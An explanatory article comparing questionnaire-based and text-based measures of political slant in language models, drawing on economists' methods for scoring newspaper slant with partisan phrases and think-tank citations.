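# Text-based slant measures of language model output compared with survey instruments

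## What are text-based slant measures and survey instruments?

Text-based slant measures and survey instruments are two ways to estimate the political lean of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A survey instrument is a fixed set of questions with fixed answer options, which pollsters or political scientists wrote to measure people's opinions. A researcher gives the questions to the model and scores the options it picks. A text-based slant measure is a score the researcher computes from text the model wrote, such as an essay or a news summary.

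Most early studies of slant in language models used survey instruments. Text scoring is the older method, and economists were already using it on newspapers in the 2000s, but researchers applied it to language models later. They have now used both methods on the same models, and the results agree in some respects and differ in others.

### One tax, three requests

The United States government taxes the assets that wealthy people leave when they die. Most Republican politicians want to abolish the tax, and most Democratic politicians want to keep it. A researcher can use at least three methods to study how a model handles the issue.

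One kind of survey item asks the model how much it agrees with a statement, such as "The government should abolish the tax on inherited wealth. Strongly disagree, disagree, agree, strongly agree." Researchers often add a forced choice, an instruction to pick one listed option and add nothing. The researcher converts the model's answer to a number, say −2 for "strongly disagree" and +2 for "strongly agree", where positive numbers are right-leaning. Averaging the numbers across items gives a lean estimate, which is the position a survey instrument assigns to a model on a left-right or similar scale. The Political Compass Test, a web questionnaire popular in this research, works in roughly this way. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) states the underlying assumption that the score captures a stable property of the model. Researchers make the same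 assumption when they give such questionnaires to people.

Another approach is to ask the model for an essay, with a prompt such as "Write a short essay about the tax on inherited wealth." The model gives an open-ended response, an answer in its own words. The researcher can then count politically loaded phrases in the essay or give it to an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's text. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) built requests of this kind from real users' conversations, combining templates such as "write a blog about" with 212 political issues. Its LLM judge placed each response on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. An essay that listed only the benefits of the inheritance tax would score 1, and one that praised the tax but briefly conceded a drawback would score 2.

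The researcher can also give the model a news article about a Senate vote on the tax and ask for a three-sentence summary. This task does not ask for the model's opinion, and the summary should be faithful to the article. The researcher therefore measures slant by comparing the summary with the article. For example, the summary might include only one side when the article quoted both. A summary of a left-leaning article will usually lean left too, so scoring the summary alone would attribute the newspaper's slant to the model.

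People make these requests at very different rates. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use. About two-thirds of the writing messages asked for work on text the user had supplied, such as editing, translating or summarising it. Researchers began to doubt political questionnaires mainly because people don't normally use chatbots to fill them in. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) focused on this objection in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* and showed that models' answers changed without the multiple-choice format. Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) start from much the same objection. The political scientist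 Andrew Hall likewise told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that the size of a slant is hard to gauge without an actual use case.

Questionnaires have advantages over text-based measures. Shibani Santurkar, who led an early comparison of models with American public opinion, pointed out in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) that experts design survey questions carefully and that multiple choice avoids some known problems with open-ended questions. Her team could also compare each model's answers with those of 60 demographic groups, because people had already answered the same questions. Text-based measures lack a comparable baseline, such as a collection of essays on the inheritance tax by a representative sample of Americans.

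### Vocabulary, framing and stance

A single option on a questionnaire carries one piece of political information. A paragraph carries several, and they need not agree.

Slant is most visible in vocabulary. Opponents of the inheritance tax call it the "death tax", while its supporters say "estate tax". In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) counted both terms in speeches in the House of Representatives in 2005. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Both terms are partisan phrases, meaning that politicians of one party use them much more often than politicians of the other.

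Framing is the choice of which aspects, causes and values a text stresses, whatever position it takes. For example, one writer may present the inheritance tax as a question of fairness to heirs, and another as a question of inequality. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026), a study of how models label and summarise news, describes how news outlets report the same event but stress different values and causal explanations.

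Stance is the position a text takes for or against a policy, claim or person. Here, the position is either to abolish the tax or to keep it.

The invented sentences below combine the layers in different ways. "Left" and "right" refer to the usual American party associations.

| Sentence | Vocabulary | Framing | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Congress should repeal the death tax, because parents who built up a farm should be free to leave it to their children." | right | right (fairness to heirs) | right (abolish) |
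| "Congress should keep the death tax, because without it a few families would own more of the country every generation." | right | left (inequality) | left (keep) |
| "Congress should repeal the estate tax, because the richest families avoid it through trusts and the wealth gap grows anyway." | left | left (inequality) | right (abolish) |
| "The estate tax takes a share of what parents saved for their children." | left | right (fairness to heirs) | none |

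A phrase counter would classify the sentence about keeping the death tax as right-leaning, a judge of stance would classify it as left-leaning, and neither would be wrong. The sentence about parents' savings takes no position, so a stance scale would label it neutral, even though it gives readers a reason to dislike the tax. "Estate tax" is also the tax's ordinary legal name, so a writer who uses it may not be signalling a political view, but a count of partisan phrases would still record a Democratic term.

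Researchers who label news by hand make similar divisions. The guidelines in *You Are What You Read* (2026), a dataset of Hindi political news, have separate labels for loaded words (a politician is "stubborn"), framing (a protest becomes "chaos") and the outlet's approval or disapproval of a political actor. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) divides bias differently, with a separate definition for selective coverage, in which an outlet keeps returning to one side's scandals and ignores comparable ones on the other. This pattern is hard to see in one article because it depends on what the outlet leaves out across many articles. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) argues more generally for scoring more than stance, because framing can sway a reader without any explicit position.

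The layers are scored separately, but they affect one another. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed ones. A question's vocabulary can therefore change the stance of the answer. This matters for both kinds of measure, because questionnaire items and essay requests both have to name their topic.

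### What counts as zero

Slant here means the degree to which a text resembles or favours one political side, relative to a stated reference. Gentzkow and Shapiro say their newspaper index can place one newspaper to the left or right of another, but that calling a newspaper "less slanted" has no meaning. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that political bias has no clear definition, because "bias" implies a departure from neutrality and political neutrality has no clear definition.

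Researchers pick a neutral reference, the point that a measure treats as zero slant, and it helps a great deal if they say which one. For phrase counts, it may be the midpoint between the two parties' speech. For summaries, it is the source article. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives an LLM judge one left-wing and one right-wing text and has it place a response between them on a five-point scale, where 3 means balanced. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) uses the Swiss parliament as its reference. It compares 66 models with 184 elected members who filled in the same questionnaire, and all the models landed to the left of the members' average position. Using American legislators instead would move the zero point, even if the models' answers stayed the same.

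None of these methods measures accuracy. In *A Measure of Media Bias*, Groseclose and Milyo insist that bias in their sense has nothing to do with honesty, and they suggest "slant" for readers who reserve "bias" for falsehood. Their examples are true reports from March 2002. The *New York Times* wrote that the tax authorities were auditing more of the working poor and fewer people with incomes above $100,000. The *Washington Times* wrote that Congress had set aside $304,000 to restore opera houses, but did not mention how tiny a part of the budget that was. Liberals are more likely to bring up the audits, and conservatives the opera houses. An essay on the inheritance tax can be slanted in the same way if it dwells only on how few estates pay the tax, or only on the family firms that heirs had to sell.

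Some economists tie bias to accuracy. Under a definition that Groseclose and Milyo attribute to Mullainathan and Shleifer, a journalist is unbiased only if the report includes all the relevant facts. Nobody can list all the relevant facts, so the definition is close to useless for measurement. But the relative definition also has a drawback, which Groseclose and Milyo's own hypothetical about free trade illustrates. Suppose most of the facts favour free trade, while liberals and moderates in Congress believe it is harmful and mostly talk about its problems. A balanced reporter would have to give more facts in favour of trade under the accuracy definition, but more facts against it under Groseclose and Milyo's. A model whose essays score zero for slant, exactly midway between two parties, may therefore be repeating an error that both parties share.

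### Which model, and how steady a score

The kind of model tested also matters. A base model is trained to predict the next word over an enormous body of text, and it can only continue text. An instruction-tuned model, the kind people use in chatbots, is a base model trained further to answer users. A base model may respond to a questionnaire item by writing another one, since that is a plausible continuation. The two kinds can also lean differently. In 2023 work described by Stanford HAI, models trained only on internet text tended towards the views of lower-income, less educated or conservative Americans, while models refined with human feedback tended towards the views of liberal, better-educated and richer Americans.

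Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same model agree. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about the 62 Political Compass propositions in ten near-identical wordings, such as asking for its "view" or its "thoughts", and got contradictory answers on 23 propositions. The model is old, but the check is still appropriate, and text measures need it too. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that the closed LLM judges tested did not agree reliably on subjective properties of a text.

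Convergent validity is agreement between different methods meant to measure the same thing. Low reliability limits this agreement. Under the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.6 and an essay score has a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation should be no more than about 0.65, even if both methods capture exactly the same trait. A modest correlation may therefore reflect noise as much as a real difference between what the methods measure.

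Modest correlations between measures are common even for human writing. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) compared two dictionary-based methods of inferring ideology on 356 people and found a rank correlation of 0.314, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One of the methods records which politicians a person mentions but not whether the person likes them, so the two methods partly measured different things.

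### Three questions about agreement

"Do the measures agree?" is really several questions, and studies that answer different ones can look as if they contradict each other.

The loosest test of agreement is whether both measures put a model on the same side of zero. A stricter test is whether they rank a set of models in the same order from left to right. Suppose three imaginary models are scored on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A questionnaire puts A at −0.6, B at −0.4 and C at −0.2, while essays put A at −0.1, B at −0.2 and C at −0.3. The measures agree on direction because every score is left of zero, but they rank the models in opposite orders. Someone who only wants to know whether the chatbots lean left would get the same answer from both measures. Someone who wants the chatbot nearest the centre would choose C based on the questionnaire and A based on the essays.

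Besides giving models the questionnaire, Barmettler had them vote on real Swiss referendums. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but with centrist parties on the referendums. The rank correlation between the eight models' positions on the two was −0.25, which is indistinguishable from no relation with so few models. Both instruments used forced choice, so neither was a text-based measure. Since two closed-format instruments can apparently disagree this much, it would be rash to attribute every gap between surveys and text-based measures to the text.

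The measures may also differ in the pattern they find across issues, which a single average can hide. Barmettler cites work by Ceron and colleagues (2024) in which models leaned left on the environment and welfare and right on law and order. Suppose a questionnaire and a set of essays both put a model at −0.3 overall, but the questionnaire's figure comes almost entirely from taxes and the essays' figure almost entirely from immigration. The averages match, yet the two measures would lead a reader to expect quite different things from the model's writing on the inheritance tax.

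## How is a lean estimated from a questionnaire?

To estimate a model's lean, a researcher chooses a questionnaire, writes a prompt around each item, gets the model to pick an option, repeats the test several times, decides how to count refusals, and converts the answers to a score. Researchers make these choices differently, which is one reason two studies can give the same model the same test and get different scores.

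### Choosing the questions

The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. A weighted sum of the answers gives two scores between −10 and +10, one for economics (left to right) and one for social questions (libertarian to authoritarian). The weights are secret, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructs them almost exactly. The researchers submitted 372 random sets of answers to the test's website and fitted a linear formula to the resulting scores. By their count, 18 items affect the economic score and 43 the social score, while one item about monopolies affects neither. Because the economic score depends on fewer items, each has a larger effect. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average for an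 economic item, compared with 0.47 points for a social item.

8values and SapplyValues are web quizzes of the same kind. 8values has 70 items and four axes (economy, diplomacy, government and society), and SapplyValues has 46 items and three axes.

Researchers can also borrow items from professional surveys. One source is the World Values Survey, an academic project that has tracked people's attitudes for decades. Another is the typology quiz from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, which sorts Americans into political groups. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took their baseline questions from the national election studies of the United States, Britain and Australia.

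Political parties also answer voting advice questionnaires, so a model's answers can be compared with theirs. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat had 38 statements for the 2025 federal election. Kurtulus (2025) put each one to ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek 100 times, in German and in English, and calculated how often the answers matched each party's official position. This score doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of which statements are left-wing. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* has models vote on real parliamentary motions instead.

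The Political Compass has drawn the most criticism. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, point out that its makers documented little about how they wrote the propositions or whom they tested them on. Some propositions have little to do with politics, such as one about whether astrology is accurate, and others are loaded. The choice of questionnaire also decides which side GPT-3.5 appears to be on about government assistance. It agreed with a Political Compass item saying that people who refuse to work should not expect society's support, which counts as right-wing, and with a World Values Survey item saying that the government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-wing.

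*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent basis for comparing many models and cites Rozado's finding that different tests point in the same direction. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), the 24 models Rozado tested averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, and they also scored left of centre on three other political quizzes. This shows that the result isn't specific to one website, but quizzes written in a similar style could share the same flaws.

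Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass, 8values and SapplyValues to 26 models. The three economic scores correlated at 0.91 to 0.92, so the economic axis seems fairly reliable for ranking models. The social score of the Political Compass had almost no correlation (0.03) with the SapplyValues measure of attitudes to authority, but correlated at 0.72 with its measure of cultural progressivism. A model that the Political Compass labels "libertarian" may therefore just be progressive on questions such as sex and religion, and the social axis needs a different name.

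### Getting the model to answer

In a typical prompt, Sakhawat and colleagues told the model that it was answering a standardised survey for academic research, listed the options and required it to reply with only a code, such as "SA" for "strongly agree". Researchers force a choice like this because models often won't pick an option otherwise. Röttger and colleagues found 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass by February 2024, and 10 of them forced a choice.

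They then tested ten models without forcing them to choose an option. Four models, three of them versions of GPT, never gave a valid answer (a single option from the list). The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to 75.8% of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model couldn't hold an opinion. But only 6 were plain refusals, while 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 for one side. When forced, GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time. Forcing had almost no effect on GPT-4, even when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job.

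Röttger and colleagues conclude that if a model doesn't pick a side by default, the side it picks when forced to is poor evidence about the model. I think this is right for claims about what ordinary users see. Forced answers may still indicate what a user who insists on a yes or no would see, but such users are probably rare.

Newer models refuse less often, at least on some tests. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), seven models took the 8values test, and Claude's ordinary runs were missing only three answers, all of them refusals. But when Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put a short biography of the user before each question, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of prompts, and it failed to answer more often when the biography was conservative.

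How a researcher treats refusals can change the score a lot. Suppose a model gives the most left-wing answer (−2) on five items and refuses five others. The average is −2 if the researcher drops the refusals and −1 if they count them as neutral (0). Neither method is obviously correct, so a study should at least report how many answers were missing and on which topics.

Researchers also repeat the test, because models usually generate text with some randomness. Sakhawat and colleagues ran each questionnaire ten times per model, starting a new conversation each time. Claude Sonnet 4's position on the Political Compass barely changed between runs, while Command R's runs were typically about one point from their average position.

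Another approach is to turn the randomness off, so that the model always gives its most probable answer. This can make a model look steadier than it is. If "agree" has a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49%, the model will output "agree" every time, and a trivial change to the prompt may switch every answer to "disagree". *Navigating the digital spectrum* avoids this by reading the probability of each option directly and calculating an average score from them.

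Models may also favour an option because of its position in the list. Under the reconstructed weights, a model that always picked the first option on the Political Compass, ignoring the content, would score 4.36 points from zero on the social axis. The researchers therefore reversed the order of the options and their labels in some prompts and averaged the results. This cancels out the position effect, but it also means that a model that ignores the questions scores zero and looks like a centrist. The smallest model they tested, Gemma 3 1B, scored near zero, and its individual answers leaned left exactly as often as chance would predict. The largest Gemma model gave left-leaning answers on 71% of economic items.

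### Converting answers to a score

Faulborn and colleagues use a simple formula. They label every statement as left or right, and for each side they calculate

bias = share of answers agreeing − share of answers disagreeing

The shares leave out answers that have nothing to do with the statement. The total is then

total bias = (bias right − bias left) / 2

It runs from −1 for fully left to +1 for fully right. (The paper's prose describes the subtraction the other way round, but the equation is the one that fits the signs.)

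Suppose a model agrees with 70% of the left statements, disagrees with 10% and is neutral on the rest. Its left bias is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. It agrees with 30% of the right statements and disagrees with 50%, so its right bias is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The total is (−0.2 − 0.6) / 2 = −0.4, which is moderately left.

The subtraction cancels out a model's tendency to agree with whatever it reads. If a model agrees with 80% of the statements on each side and disagrees with 10%, both parts are 0.7 and the total is zero. This is intended, because under this measure a model isn't biased if it agrees with both a statement and its opposite. But a model that stays neutral on everything also scores zero, so the total should be reported with its two parts.

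Their study used 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey. GPT-4 rewrote each statement twice, once in different words and once with the opposite political meaning. Combining the original and both rewrites with ten lead-ins, such as "Please give your opinion on the provided statement", gave 30 prompts per statement. Eleven models answered each prompt three times, for a total of 88,110 responses.

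All but one of the lead-ins let the model answer in its own words, so this is a hybrid method that uses survey questions but computes scores from text. The researchers used a classifier to label each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. An existing classifier did badly, so they trained it further on 1,320 answers that one of them had labelled by hand. It then achieved an F1 score of 0.93 on 264 answers that two of them had labelled, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false calls.

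That figure covers only answers where the classifier's confidence was at least 0.9. The researchers discarded the rest, about 33% of the data. The discarded answers were probably not a random sample, since hedged answers are harder to classify than blunt ones. Losing neutral answers pushes a score away from zero. If half of the neutral answers to left statements were discarded in the example above, the left bias would rise from 0.6 to 0.67.

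The models were mostly from 2023, including Llama 2, Falcon, GPT-3.5 and an early GPT-4, so their scores are out of date. None was clearly on the right. The base models scored close to zero, most instruction-tuned models scored to the left of them, and GPT-4 was nearly in the centre.

The comparison between the two questionnaires has held up better over time. The Political Compass put GPT-3.5 further left than the World Values Survey items did. The two rankings of the 11 models had a Kendall's tau of 0.71 on economic issues and 0.6 on cultural ones, which means that roughly 47 and 44 of the 55 possible pairs of models came out in the same order. Switching questionnaires would therefore reverse the order of about one pair in six.

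### The same items in free text

Röttger and colleagues also removed the answer options and asked Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 to write about the same 62 propositions in ten settings, such as a blog post or an opinion piece. They still told the models to take a clear stance. GPT-4 then labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels in 99% of cases for Mistral and 100% for GPT-3.5.

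GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. On economic items, about two thirds of the changes were from left to right, and on social items most were from authoritarian to libertarian.

Every switch went from "agree" to "disagree", so a simpler explanation than the models being more right-wing when they write freely is that the format changed how readily they agreed with anything. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models tend to answer "yes". A left-leaning model mostly agrees with left-wing propositions, so if it becomes less agreeable, most of the agreement it loses will be with those propositions. On the social axis, disagreeing also moves the score in the same direction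 on 31 of the 43 items. The experiment shows that format strongly affects the answers, but it can't show whether the models' politics changed too. The method of Faulborn and colleagues, which uses reversed statements, is better suited to separating a model's politics from its tendency to agree.

Free-text answers were also sensitive to wording. GPT-3.5 took both sides of 13 propositions depending on the writing task, compared with 23 in the multiple-choice format. Mistral did so on 10, compared with 14.

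In PRISM, the model writes a short essay on each proposition, and an LLM judge rates how far the essay agrees with the proposition. The method uses essays because models are expected to refuse less often when given a task than when asked for their opinion. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, used PRISM with the Political Compass on 27 models and collected over 17,000 essays. On a sample of 248 essays, their judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, agreed with human raters 90.3% of the time about which side an essay took.

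They also mapped the range of views each model would express, or its "Overton window", a term from political theory for the range of views that a society finds acceptable. They told the model to write as eight extreme characters, such as an authoritarian left-winger, and measured how much of the compass its essays covered. The default score alone would make GPT-4 and DeepSeek V2 look almost the same, since both were near the centre, but GPT-4 covered 45% of the compass and DeepSeek V2 covered under 6%.

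Three of their models also appear in the study by Sakhawat and colleagues, who used the same 62 propositions with forced choice. This allows a rough comparison of the two formats on more recent models. Each cell shows the economic score, then the social score.

| Model | Picking an option (Sakhawat and colleagues) | Writing essays (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | −5.9, −5.8 | −6.2, −6.3 |
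| Llama 4 Scout | −3.2, −4.4 | −6.4, −4.7 |
| GPT-4o | −2.8, −4.9 | −0.4, −3.2 |

Llama 4 Scout was 3.2 points further left on economics in the essays than on the questionnaire, GPT-4o was 2.4 points closer to the centre, and GPT-5 mini's score hardly changed. The two studies used different settings and perhaps different versions of the models, so the format may not explain all of the difference. Still, there is no sign of a constant gap that a researcher could subtract to convert one kind of score into the other.

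The essay scores put Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two quite different models, at exactly the same position, 0.4 and 2.4. I suspect this is an artifact of how the scoring handled neutral or refused essays, because the Political Compass has no neutral option to convert them to.

Another problem is how to extract a multiple-choice answer from a model. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways to do this, using ten models and 32 million responses. The models were imitating human voters, so the study doesn't measure the models' own lean, but the extraction problem is the same. One common method uses only the probabilities for the first word of the answer. Another lets the model choose only from the valid options, and a third lets it write freely and then classify its own text.

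The researchers checked whether each technique gave the same answers when they reordered or relabelled the options. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the largest models scored 0.27 with first-word probabilities, 0.74 with the restricted pick and 0.76 with free writing and classification. A well-run multiple-choice test can therefore be about as consistent as free text. Some of the instability that people attribute to questionnaires may come from how the researcher extracts the answer.

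### Rewording compared with differences between models

Röttger and colleagues also found that the overall scores changed across the ten wordings they tried in the multiple-choice format. When they asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, its position on the compass moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). This shift was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same compass in 2020.

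Sakhawat and colleagues reached a much more reassuring result when they tested seven newer models with ten lead-ins from that study. On the five axes they report, the model accounted for 90% to 98% of the variance in scores and the lead-in for 0.4% to 1.7%.

The two results can be reconciled because the share of variance due to the lead-ins depends on how much the models differ from each other. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the lead-ins add a standard deviation of 0.2, the lead-ins account for about 1% of the variance. If the models were very similar, the same effect would account for a much larger share. One of the seven models scored in the libertarian-right quarter of the compass, where none of the 26 models in the main study did, and such an outlier raises the share of variance due to model identity.

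The analysis also counts only the average shift a lead-in causes across all the models. If "state your opinion" moves one model left and another right, the shifts cancel out in the average and become part of the unexplained remainder, which was four to eight times as large as the lead-in's share. Because each model answered each version only once, there is no way to tell how much of the remainder is random noise and how much comes from models responding differently to the same wording.

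The study also kept the same answer format throughout and did not reword the propositions, on the grounds that changing a standard test could spoil it. It therefore supports the narrow conclusion that, with forced choice, changing the lead-in rarely makes one of these models look like another. It doesn't address the objection that free-text answers would give different results.

Other studies mostly fall between these two. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that generation settings such as randomness had little effect on scores, while the phrasing of the prompt could change them significantly. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports that rewording sometimes flipped the votes of smaller models but did not change the overall pattern of party agreement. *Measuring Political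 Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models and found that they kept the same stance on an issue across several prompting strategies in 118 of 216 cases. Changing the language of the prompt had the biggest effect.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* tested eight models on the Political Compass under 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other details. Switching between 14 languages often moved a score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. A shift of that size won't turn a model at −5 into a right-wing one, but it could easily reorder GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which Sakhawat and colleagues placed within half a point of each other on economics. I would trust a questionnaire to show which side of zero a strongly leaning model is on, but not to rank models with similar scores.

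### Results for newer models

Recent questionnaire studies still find a left lean. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* tested six models, most of them from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the Political Compass items, scored from −2 to +2, the averages ran from −0.42 for Llama 4 Maverick to −1.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six were also left of centre on 25 items from Pew's typology quiz, with scores between −0.18 and −0.70. The Swiss parliamentary questionnaire described earlier also showed a left lean, across 66 models.

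Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested models released in 2026, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, in both multiple choice and free text. The questions they asked in both formats were deliberately politically loaded. For the seven open-weight models, answers in the two formats correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side in 70.6% of cases.

Noise in the scoring probably explains only part of the gap. The three LLM judges' ratings of the free text had pairwise correlations of 0.70 to 0.79. If we take 0.7 as the reliability of the text scores and assume 0.9 for multiple choice, the highest correlation we could expect between the two is about 0.79.

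Models differed widely in how often swapping a contested term changed their multiple-choice answers. GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9%. One wording per item may therefore be enough for some current models but misleading for others, and a researcher can't tell which without testing several wordings.

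## How did economists measure newspaper slant?

A newspaper can't be surveyed like a person, so economists placed newspapers on a left-right scale by comparing their text with the speech of members of Congress. Votes and election results show roughly where each member stands, and transcripts show how each member talks. Economists can therefore work out how language differs along the scale and find the point that best matches a newspaper's language, even if the newspaper takes no position on anything.

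### Citations of think tanks

Groseclose and Milyo's 2005 study, *A Measure of Media Bias*, used citations of think tanks (policy research organisations) in politicians' speeches and in news stories. The politicians' positions came from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal pressure group that scores members of Congress on their votes and gives more liberal members higher scores. Nakov, Sencar and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media*, describe the result as an ADA score for each news outlet, based on the think tanks that both outlets and members cited.

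Suppose members of Congress with ADA scores around 80 cite a left-leaning think tank three times as often as a right-leaning one, and members with scores around 20 do the reverse. A newspaper that cites the left-leaning think tank three times as often would score about 80, and one that cites the two equally often would score about 50.

The main objection to counting think-tank citations is that the researcher has to decide in advance which sources count. Gentzkow and Shapiro made this point in the 2006 version of their paper. They expected a more precise measure from using congressional data to identify the telling phrases, and they noted that a think-tank count is no use where the press rarely cites think tanks. A local paper's story about a school budget, for example, probably cites none. Groseclose and Milyo scored 20 outlets, while Gentzkow and Shapiro scored more than 400 newspapers.

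The two methods gave similar results where they overlapped. Both put the *Washington Post* to the left of the *Washington Times*, and by both measures the average outlet resembled a left-of-centre member of Congress.

### Choosing the phrases

Gentzkow and Shapiro started with the 2005 Congressional Record, the transcript of what members say in the House and Senate. A script split the text by speaker, dropped very common words such as "to" and "the", and reduced the remaining words to their roots, so that "tax cut" and "tax cuts" counted as one phrase. It then counted each speaker's two-word and three-word phrases. Single words were less useful because most appear in too many contexts.

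This produced millions of phrases, too many to search for in newspapers, so Gentzkow and Shapiro shortened the list in two steps. They first kept only the two-word phrases that appeared in 200 to 15,000 newspaper headlines between 2000 and 2005, and the three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 1,000. This removed procedural phrases such as "yield the remainder of my time", which members of Congress say constantly but newspapers almost never print. It also removed phrases such as "third quarter", which are too common to be good evidence of anyone's politics.

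They then ranked the remaining phrases by a chi-square statistic, which measures how far the parties' use of a phrase departs from equal use:

χ² = (R·D′ − D·R′)² / [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)]

R and D are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase. R′ and D′ are their uses of all other phrases of the same length. (The textbook version also multiplies by the total number of phrases, which doesn't change the ranking.)

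A simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would be a worse guide. If one Republican says a phrase once and no Democrat says it, the ratio is infinite, even though the difference may well be chance. If each party utters 100,000 phrases, that phrase gets a chi-square of 0.000005 under this formula. "Death tax", with 365 Republican uses and 35 Democratic ones, gets 0.00136, about 273 times as high.

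Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the 500 highest-scoring phrases of each length. "Death tax" came third among the Republican phrases. Some other phrases match party strategists' advice. In a 2005 memo about reforming Social Security, the public pension system, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz told candidates to say "personal accounts" and never "private accounts". "Personal accounts" is on the Republican list, and "private accounts" is on the Democratic list.

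But the lists also include "Rosa Parks" and "trade deficit" on the Democratic side, and "natural gas", "Saddam Hussein" and "Grand Ole Opry" on the Republican side. These phrases reflect the topics members discussed in 2005 more than their choice of words. A newspaper in a gas-producing region could therefore score further right by covering its main industry. The score alone doesn't show how much comes from slanted wording and how much from choice of topic.

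### From phrase counts to a score

For the next step, Gentzkow and Shapiro measured the ideology of each member of Congress by George W. Bush's share of the two-party vote in the member's district or state in the 2004 presidential election. A newspaper's score therefore estimates what Bush's share would be in the constituency of a member who used similar language.

For each phrase, they calculated its share of all the listed phrases that a member used. They then fitted a straight line across members:

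share = a + b × ideology

The intercept a is the share the line predicts for a member whose constituency gave Bush no votes. The slope b is how much the predicted share changes if Bush instead won every vote. It is positive for Republican phrases and negative for Democratic ones.

To score a newspaper, they took its share for each phrase, f, and looked for the ideology that best fits all the lines at once:

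score = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

The sums run over all 1,000 phrases. Each phrase alone implies a position for the newspaper, (f − a)/b. The formula averages these positions, weighting each by b², so a phrase with a slope close to zero has almost no influence.

For example, suppose the measure uses only two phrases, "death tax" with a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, and "estate tax" with a = 0.9 and b = −0.6. If a newspaper uses "death tax" 40% of the time and "estate tax" 60% of the time, the numerator is 0.6 × (0.4 − 0.1) + (−0.6) × (0.6 − 0.9) = 0.36, and the denominator is 0.6² + (−0.6)² = 0.72. The newspaper's score is 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.5, which corresponds to an evenly split constituency.

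The table adds two real newspapers and a hypothetical one that always uses "estate tax" instead of "death tax". In 2005 the *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", and the *Washington Times* used it 1.3 times as often. The scores are calculated from the invented a and b values, so they are not the newspapers' actual scores.

| Newspaper | Share "death tax" | Share "estate tax" | Toy score |
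|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, uses both | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Invented, uses only "estate tax" | 0 | 1 | −0.17 |
| *Washington Post* | 0.068 | 0.932 | −0.05 |
| *Washington Times* | 0.435 | 0.565 | 0.56 |

A newspaper that never uses "death tax" scores −0.17, which is impossible as a vote share. The score is below zero because, according to the line, even a member from a constituency with no Bush voters would say "death tax" 10% of the time.

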